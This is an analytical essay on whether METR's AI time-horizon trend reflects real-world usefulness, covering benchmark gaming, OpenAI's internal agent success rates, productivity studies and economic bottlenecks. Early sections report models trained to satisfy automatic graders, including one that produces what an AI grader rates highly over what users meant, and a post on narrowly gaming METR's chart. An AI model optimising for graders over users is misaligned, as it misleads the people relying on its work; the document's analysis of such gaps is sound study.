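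The way METR chooses tasks could also make its trend too steep. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If models improve faster at some kinds of work than others, this method favours the kinds where they improve fastest.

### Why training can raise scores faster than usefulness

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check, so anything the check leaves out has no direct effect on the model. If the check is a set of tests, code that passes them gets the full reward even when nobody else can read it. A benchmark with the same kind of check will record the whole improvement, but a colleague who has to maintain the code may benefit from only part of it.

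Developers can train models on any task that can be scored automatically. METR therefore thinks a test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real performance, which is hard to achieve. Newsroom America notes that this training helps less with work that can't be scored automatically, such as choosing a new research direction.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* shows how narrow training could raise a model's score on METR's chart. METR had published descriptions of the tasks in its main collection. According to the post, only six of the tasks used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet took people between two and four hours, and most of those six were cybersecurity contests. A model that had failed all six would succeed on at least four if it learned only to win such contests. METR has since added tasks to its suite. The weakness is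 not evidence that any developer exploited it.

Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, fit this account, in which training rewards whatever the grader rates highly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI has more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. These are first impressions, so they are weak evidence.

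### Results on work that needs judgment

METR's November update included AI research tasks that depend on judgment. Models produced no evaluation design that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR specialises in designing evaluations, so its staff may be unusually strict judges, but they are also the people who would use the designs. A bigger limitation is that models could be getting steadily closer to a useful design while still scoring zero. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but he said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

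A graded score can rise before a model reaches human level, so it would show a trend sooner. METR has a collection of rated conceptual arguments that could provide such a score. It used the collection for one of the five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Human reviewers also reject much of the code that passes automatic tests. SWE-bench tests models on reported problems from open-source software projects, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. METR examined whether the maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would accept fixes that pass. According to the summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), the maintainers rejected half of them for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

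If maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass the tests, a model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, shrinks by much more than half. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80 percent of tasks of a certain length. Rejecting half of those fixes lowers its success rate to 40 percent. On METR's curve with a β of 0.6, that drop makes the horizon 20 times shorter. A drop from 60 to 30 percent makes it eight times shorter.

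The rejected fixes still have some value. Maintainers also send back work by human contributors, and a model could correct many convention violations after one comment. A single rejection rate can't show whether the gap between code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would accept is closing.

Automatic scoring doesn't make a task easy for AI, as METR found in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared what people and AI agents would have to spend for the same gain. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each extra 1 percent of speed.

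METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. At best, AI was the cheaper option for budgets up to $3,300.

The clock scores every attempt exactly, but someone still has to choose what to try. The volunteers had already found 77 improvements before that record, and two of the most active told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

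### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers actually wanted done. In October 2026 the agents succeeded without human help on 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 percent in March, and on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. The rates for particular kinds of task come from OpenAI and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

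| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Differences in task length may explain some of this spread. But a coding task comes last even though developers have trained models heavily on code, probably because code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and so requires more context than a typical test task. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* shows a similar pattern for broader categories between August and October, with 69 percent success in communication, 58 percent in analysis and 43 percent in building research infrastructure.

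OpenAI explained in its September report that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and that the success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This makes the rates too high if most of the uncertain tasks failed. The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that agents' work can seem complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

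OpenAI warned in November that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae. In September it had reported that the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, where they succeed most often, had increased notably since January. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79 percent for monitoring tasks and 25 percent for tasks involving serving code. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the two combined, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent even though the model hasn't improved.

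Researchers also gave agents more high-level work as the year went on, which would lower the success rate. The change in tasks could therefore have biased the trend in either direction. OpenAI could check which by giving its October model a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Fewer people came to the sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

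In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35 percent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is compatible with this claim because the rate excludes human help, which the definition allows. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of that length involved at least one human intervention.

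### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts company records into time horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. He finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmarks imply horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

Those longer horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the gap doesn't depend on the conversion. Naam reads METR's own chart as showing an 80 percent horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is already 15 times OpenAI's figure, and OpenAI's agents were probably using stronger models by October.

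Part of the gap comes from METR timing contractors who are new to a project. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. If the companies' estimates refer to such experts and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. Failures on real work would then explain less of the gap, although the agents would be no more useful.

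Naam adjusted OpenAI's horizon upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools that agents use. This adjustment is fair for measuring the model's ability, but less fair for measuring its usefulness at work, where people also have to cope with vague requests and broken tools.

The correction matters a great deal at high success rates. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 percent of the time, and improving an agent would hardly change its 80 percent horizon. METR makes the same point about faulty test tasks, which could leave every model with a 99 percent horizon of zero.

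Naam thinks uncertainty about this correction doesn't change his conclusions much. The table tests this by repeating the earlier curve fit to OpenAI's March and October rates, assuming a fixed share of the tasks was impossible in both months. The shares are illustrative because nobody has measured the true one.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
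|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

Naam's conclusion that the gap is large still holds, since even 44 minutes is about a twelfth of nine hours. He is on much less certain ground in concluding that growth is slow, because if 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, the 80 percent horizon on the rest doubled every six months rather than every 19.

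### Whether the gap is growing

Google has published data for only one period, so only OpenAI's data can help show whether the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is constant or the two are improving at different rates.

At low success rates, OpenAI's agents improved quickly. In March they succeeded at 23 percent of tasks of two to four hours, and in October they succeeded at 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which they succeed 23 percent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, a conclusion that doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

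If METR's horizon keeps doubling every four months, the fitted rates, uncorrected for impossible tasks, imply that the gap would double in 20 months at 50 percent success and in about five months at 80 percent.

Agents' time horizons can grow quickly at one success rate and slowly at another because agents are better at some kinds of work than others. Suppose 70 percent of short tasks are of a kind that agents have almost mastered, and the other 30 percent are like serving code, where they succeed a quarter of the time. Even if agents did the first kind perfectly, they would succeed at only 77.5 percent of short tasks, so they would not reach 80 percent at any task length. They could still improve at longer tasks of the first kind, which would raise the horizon at lower success rates. The 80 percent horizon would stay low until agents improved at the second kind of work, and could then rise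 quickly.

The slow growth at 80 percent could also come from the way METR fits its curve. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its estimate for short ones. METR warns that better performance on long tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. With OpenAI's October rates, for example, the fitted 80 percent horizon is 16 minutes, but it would be 32 minutes if agents had succeeded at 31 percent of tasks of four to eight hours instead of 35 percent. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better guide, because they don't require extrapolating from tasks that take hours.

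METR's 80 percent horizon has stalled before, but only for a few months. When Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent success in late 2025, its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* found such a split odd because the two horizons had historically moved together. A few months later, Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon reached four hours, about nine times as long, on Naam's reading of the chart. Some of that jump came from METR's new tasks and its correction to the curve.

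The slow growth at OpenAI may be just as brief. If both trends instead continued for another year, the gap at 80 percent success would grow from 33-fold to about 170-fold.

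## Why output grows more slowly than ability

Even if AI improved as fast at real work as on benchmarks, the companies that use it might not produce much more. A model may be able to draft a contract, but a law firm gains nothing until its lawyers use the model. Even then, clients get their contracts no sooner if a partner still takes a week to approve each draft. Ability, use and output can therefore grow at very different rates, and METR's time horizon measures only ability.

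### How unchanged steps limit the whole

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit of this kind for computers in 1967. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that goes to the work AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to eight, so with the other 20 the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

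| Share of work sped up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI speeds up only half of the work, raising that speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold increases overall speed by just 9 percent. Extending a tenfold speed-up from 80 to 95 percent of the work nearly doubles overall speed.

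Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, three in the laboratory and seven in clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total falls to 7.3 years, so the whole process is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the laboratory work were instant, the trials would still take seven years, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients get better. This calculation leaves out quality, though. If AI picked better candidates, so that two in ten passed their trials instead of one, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

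Writing code is only part of releasing software. People also decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If writing code takes 40 percent of the time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the release by a factor of only 1.6.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every product needs the same mix of work. In practice, a team can sometimes use more of whatever has become cheap. Kwa gives a more general formula that allows for this:

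speed-up = (*p* × *s*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *p*)^(1/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If 80 percent of the work goes ten times as fast, a σ of 0.25 gives a speed-up of 4.2, with a maximum of about 8.5 however fast that work goes. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches 6.3 and the maximum grows without limit. The limit that human work places on AI's effect therefore has to be measured, and the best data so far come from software.

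### Whether AI makes developers faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that became a standard argument against claims of large productivity gains. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, yet afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent.

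A model that can do some of the work may still slow people down if they have to check everything it produces. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes, and instructing the model and checking its result takes 30. If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the developer redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes 72 minutes, 20 percent longer than without AI. If it succeeds 70 percent of the time, the average falls to 48 minutes, 20 percent less than without AI. In this invented example, a moderate gain in reliability turns a slowdown into a speed-up.

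The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are so old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

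METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

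AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median self-reported speedup from AI was 3x, but the median self-reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR attributes the gap to people also using AI for low-value extras, such as an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

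Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers were in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### From code to finished software

Company records can measure output without asking people how productive they feel. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting, or merging, it.

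Pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this rise had causes that affected the whole company. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The gain began at about 12 percent and grew as people used the tools more. The tools were not assigned at random, and other methods gave average gains of 14 to 42 percent. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

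The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

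Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. AI-written requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review. By contrast, He and colleagues found more comments but no extra rounds.

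A merged change is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete code as people type, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

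| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits came with only 30 percent more releases. Under Amdahl's law, a 17-fold speed-up in one step would raise output by 30 percent if that step had taken about a quarter of the work. The law fits only loosely, because so much extra code is evidence against a strict bottleneck, as it was at Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At that value, human work is a strong but not absolute bottleneck, and even unlimited automation of the earlier stages produces only a finite gain.

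The study also covers four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit.

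### Adoption and profit

The gap is even wider in company earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent of those who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. But only 37 percent said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 percent said AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5 percent of those earnings, a share that was also unchanged.

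Adoption did grow at large companies over that year. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share who said their company was scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. Among those from smaller companies, it stayed at 22 percent.

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The survey counts organisations with any gain, so one whose gain grew from 1 to 4 percent of earnings would not change either share. A company that had just started using agents might have higher costs and no benefit yet. Competition also passes some benefits on to customers as lower prices, so they never reach profits. Still, if AI had already transformed most companies, both shares should have risen.

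Companies may also hesitate to use abilities that AI already has. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that METR's record result for Claude Mythos Preview would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution is reasonable when a model fails half of its longest tasks and nobody can predict which ones it will fail.

### The slow-diffusion view

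Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expected such a gap. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that transformative economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They still consider "normal" technology important. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as a separate species.

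Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In a legal example from Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent progress in generative AI has been invention. Narayanan's slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. People first use a new product for simple things, such as making a small app, and only later change how they work and live to suit it.

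Each stage has its own pace, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up diffusion. A company can install a new model in a day, but it may need years to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and rebuild its procedures. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a technology's social effects depend on how people use it and are hard to predict from the technology alone. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had expected did not materialise.

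Computers provide a precedent for such a lag. He and colleagues note that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work, taught new skills and decentralised decisions. But this doesn't establish how long the lag will be for AI. Companies had to buy and install those computers, whereas anyone with an internet connection can start using a new AI model on the day it is released.

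This view is mainly about what happens after invention, so it is compatible with steady doublings of the time horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor object separately to the idea of systems far beyond human experts. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that disputes their essay, they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with supervising AI becoming a growing share of human work. Evidence of slow diffusion doesn't settle either point.

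Slow diffusion could also slow the growth of ability itself. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that developers cannot build general AI in isolation from the wider world. If models need experience of real work to get better at it, and companies are slow to provide that work, developers will run short of the training they need. This would matter more in management or medicine than in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

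### Why the gap could close

Customers' spending is the most direct evidence against the view that AI's output is growing only slowly. Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing severalfold a year, and customers that pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. Competition from free models probably keeps prices below AI's full value. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

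But AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce. At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The extra spending may have been worth it, since $856 is a small part of an engineer's pay. But a forecaster who used AI revenue to estimate customers' output would have overestimated this company's output growth many times over.

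The share of work that AI speeds up can also grow. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks taken from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions, using over 17,000 evaluations by people in those jobs. They found that performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks at once, rather than in bursts limited to a few tasks. Demirer and colleagues likewise find that code completion affected only the writing of code, while agents also do some of the later stages.

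Suppose AI does half of a job instantly and cannot do the other half, so the job goes twice as fast. If the remaining share then halves every year, output doubles every year and reaches 64 times the original after five years. If the share falls to 20 percent and stays there, output never exceeds five times the original. Fast and slow forecasts differ largely on which steps will remain and how long they will take. Text-based tasks provide little evidence about the steps most likely to remain, such as waiting for a trial's patients or obtaining a permit.

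Organisations can also rearrange the remaining work. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to use smaller teams, move people to the late stages where work piles up and use AI to reduce the effort of approvals. The companies that gain most in McKinsey's survey have redesigned whole workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. These companies may be better managed, so others might gain less by copying them.

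The company with the doubling target moved its bottleneck within months rather than decades by giving most reviews to AI. But it did so partly by accepting code that no person had read. A hospital or a bank may not be able to do that, either for legal reasons or because a mistake would do too much harm.

### What output can reveal about ability

Weak growth in output is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. If AI does half of a job and goes from 10 times human speed to 1,000 times at that half, output rises by only 10 percent. Ordinary changes in staff or demand could hide that increase. The flat profit share in McKinsey's survey is therefore compatible with either rapid progress or none.

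But bottlenecks can't explain every disappointing result. Believers in rapid progress should expect to see it in measurements close to the work AI does, even when profits are flat. Demirer and colleagues see it in commits, where the effect grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model releases. If such measurements stopped rising while models kept improving on benchmarks, that would be a much better reason to doubt premise 3 than slow economic growth is.

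A forecast of ability also does not settle when large economic effects will occur. If AI remains unable to do 20 percent of the work, even 15 more doublings of its speed could not make the whole process more than five times as fast as it was without AI. But if AI already does 80 percent of the work at ten times human speed, taking over the other 20 percent at that speed would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 10 times. Output would nearly triple even though AI had become no faster at the work it already did.

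## What "far beyond the best human experts" would require

Under premise 4, a system with enough of the measured ability would be far beyond the best human experts. METR's time horizon measures only one way to surpass them, finishing longer tasks. A system could also do better work on the same task, work faster or in more copies, fail less often, or be expert in more fields. It can surpass experts in any one of these five ways and still fall well short in the others.

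| Standard | What would surpass the best experts | How a system could meet it and still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Finishing one coherent project that would take an expert many years | It does a large team's routine programming without one idea beyond the team's best member |
| Better work | Producing a result that no expert could match on the same task | A chess engine beats every grandmaster but can't do anything else |
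| Speed and copies | Doing expert work thousands of times faster, or in thousands of places at once | Ten thousand copies of an average lawyer write ten thousand average contracts |
| Reliability | Failing far less often than experts at the same task | A pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake, but only does arithmetic |
| Breadth | Equalling the top specialists in nearly every field | It equals the top specialist in each field but surpasses none of them |

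### What a horizon of centuries would mean

If the 50 percent horizon doubles every four months, it reaches about 650 work-years after five years. Whether a system with that horizon would be brilliant or only very careful depends on why long tasks are hard.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a chain of steps in which failing any step fails the whole task. On this account, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes each hour's worth of human work without failing 98.3 percent of the time, while a model with a horizon of 650 work-years fails about once in 1.9 million hours. A model could reach that longer horizon by making far fewer mistakes than today's models, without having better ideas.

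Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from a different intuition, that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard step. In his model, the AI draws *n* random numbers and the task draws *m*, where *m* is proportional to the task's length. The AI succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own, so its chance of success is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

This is METR's success curve with a β of 1. When Hilton fitted METR's early data, β was between 0.7 and 1.1 for all 14 AI models, roughly as he expected. On his account, a horizon of 650 work-years means an even chance of solving the hardest step in 650 years of one person's work, which is much closer to what most people mean by superhuman.

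Hilton grants that Ord's model ignores recovery from small errors and that his own ignores failures on the easier steps. Ord replied that a task is more naturally seen as a series of steps of varying difficulty. The same point on METR's chart could therefore represent a system with much better ideas or one that just makes fewer mistakes.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small test of whether AI agents can do better work on a fixed task. According to The Decoder, the project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. He praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5. METR has found that agents often beat people on simple tasks with small budgets but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

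Speed is the easiest of the five standards for AI to meet. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Running many copies can also make up for a low success rate. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 copies and 99 percent with 500.

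This works for a mathematical proof that a program can check, but not when nobody can tell the one good attempt from the 499 bad ones. Attempts by the same model also tend to succeed or fail together, and more copies don't help if the model has no chance at a problem. Nguyen and Fithian, cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that all runs of a task in METR's data had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected for independent runs.

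### Whose working time the horizon counts

Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they are not the best people in their fields. METR (2026) says top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster.

The contractors are also new to each project, which slows them down. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. The difference is two to four doublings, or roughly 9 to 17 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

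A commenter on *interpreting the metr time horizons post* agrees that an insider's advantage from knowing the code should shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs 30 hours to learn the code and then works as fast as an insider. A ten-hour job takes the newcomer four times as long, but a 1,000-hour job takes only 3 percent longer. A difference in skill would not shrink this way, because a specialist who works twice as fast as a typical professional may keep that lead on a project of any length.

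METR's human times come only from successful attempts. If METR counted a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, its estimates of task length would rise, and so would the models' horizons. In Transformer, Witkin calls the human sample "exceedingly small" and biased. Such a bias mainly shifts the level of the trend. The more important problem for premise 4 is that at least one contractor finished each of METR's timed tasks, so success on them can't show that a model can do something the best experts can't.

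### A horizon defined by beating people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than people. METR recorded how often its contractors succeeded, so the same kind of curve can describe them. If the logarithm of the odds of success is *a* − *b* × log₂(task length) for both, the curves cross where

log₂(task length) = (*a*(AI) − *a*(human)) / (*b*(AI) − *b*(human))

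GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 for METR's contractors. But the contractors' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so GPT-5 was more reliable than they were on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones. Measured by this crossover point, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50 percent horizon over the same period.

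The formula becomes unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal, because the denominator approaches zero. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40 and the contractors' was 0.38, which gives a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure literally. Both success rates are close to zero on very long tasks, and the human curve predicts only about 3 percent success even on one-month tasks.

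The result also depends almost entirely on how well people do. METR considers its human success rates too low because the contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks. On the measured curve, their chance of success at 16 hours is 22 percent. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

The projected date on which models overtake people at every task length changes much less. It is September 2026 with the measured success rates, December 2026 if people succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed at 80 percent of them. These dates rely on a curve that was fitted to a few models and reaches infinity at a finite date. Premise 4 is about surpassing experts, so comparing models with people is better than using a fixed success rate. But the people would have to be leading experts with enough time and a good reason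 to finish, and METR has no data from such people.

### From half the time to 99 percent

METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Ord's 2025 model gives a simple way to estimate how short those tasks must be. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, doubling a task's length squares its chance of success, and

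horizon at success rate *p* = 50 percent horizon × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 99 percent horizon is 0.0145 times the 50 percent horizon, or about 1/69 of it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has a 99 percent horizon of 35 minutes. Reaching 99 percent success on 40-hour tasks would take another six doublings, or two years at four months per doubling. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another tenfold increase, which is 3.3 doublings or about 13 months.

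Ord noticed that people don't fit this model. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them a 0.4 percent chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak contractors.

He revised the model in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Hamilton (2026) that uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

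chance of success = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the task's length and *s* sets the scale. The failure rate during a task is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours.

| Failure rate | Success at 4 hours | Success at 400 hours | 99% horizon |
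|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | 35 minutes |
| AI models (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 6% | 2 minutes |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 20% | 1.5 seconds |

If people and AI had equal 50 percent horizons, people would do worse than AI on short tasks and better on long ones. The last figure in the table is too low, since a competent professional can do many one-minute tasks almost without fail. This error shows that these curves become unreliable far from the data.

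METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord finds that it gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton objects that METR's curve predicts almost no errors on easy tasks, when even the best systems still make some random errors. If a model fails 2 percent of the time on even the shortest tasks, it has no 99 percent horizon.

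Moving from 50 to 99 percent success on tasks of a given length takes roughly six to eleven doublings of the time horizon, depending on the curve used. At a four-month doubling time, that is two to almost four years, which could be most of the five years in the forecast. METR estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons directly would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length.

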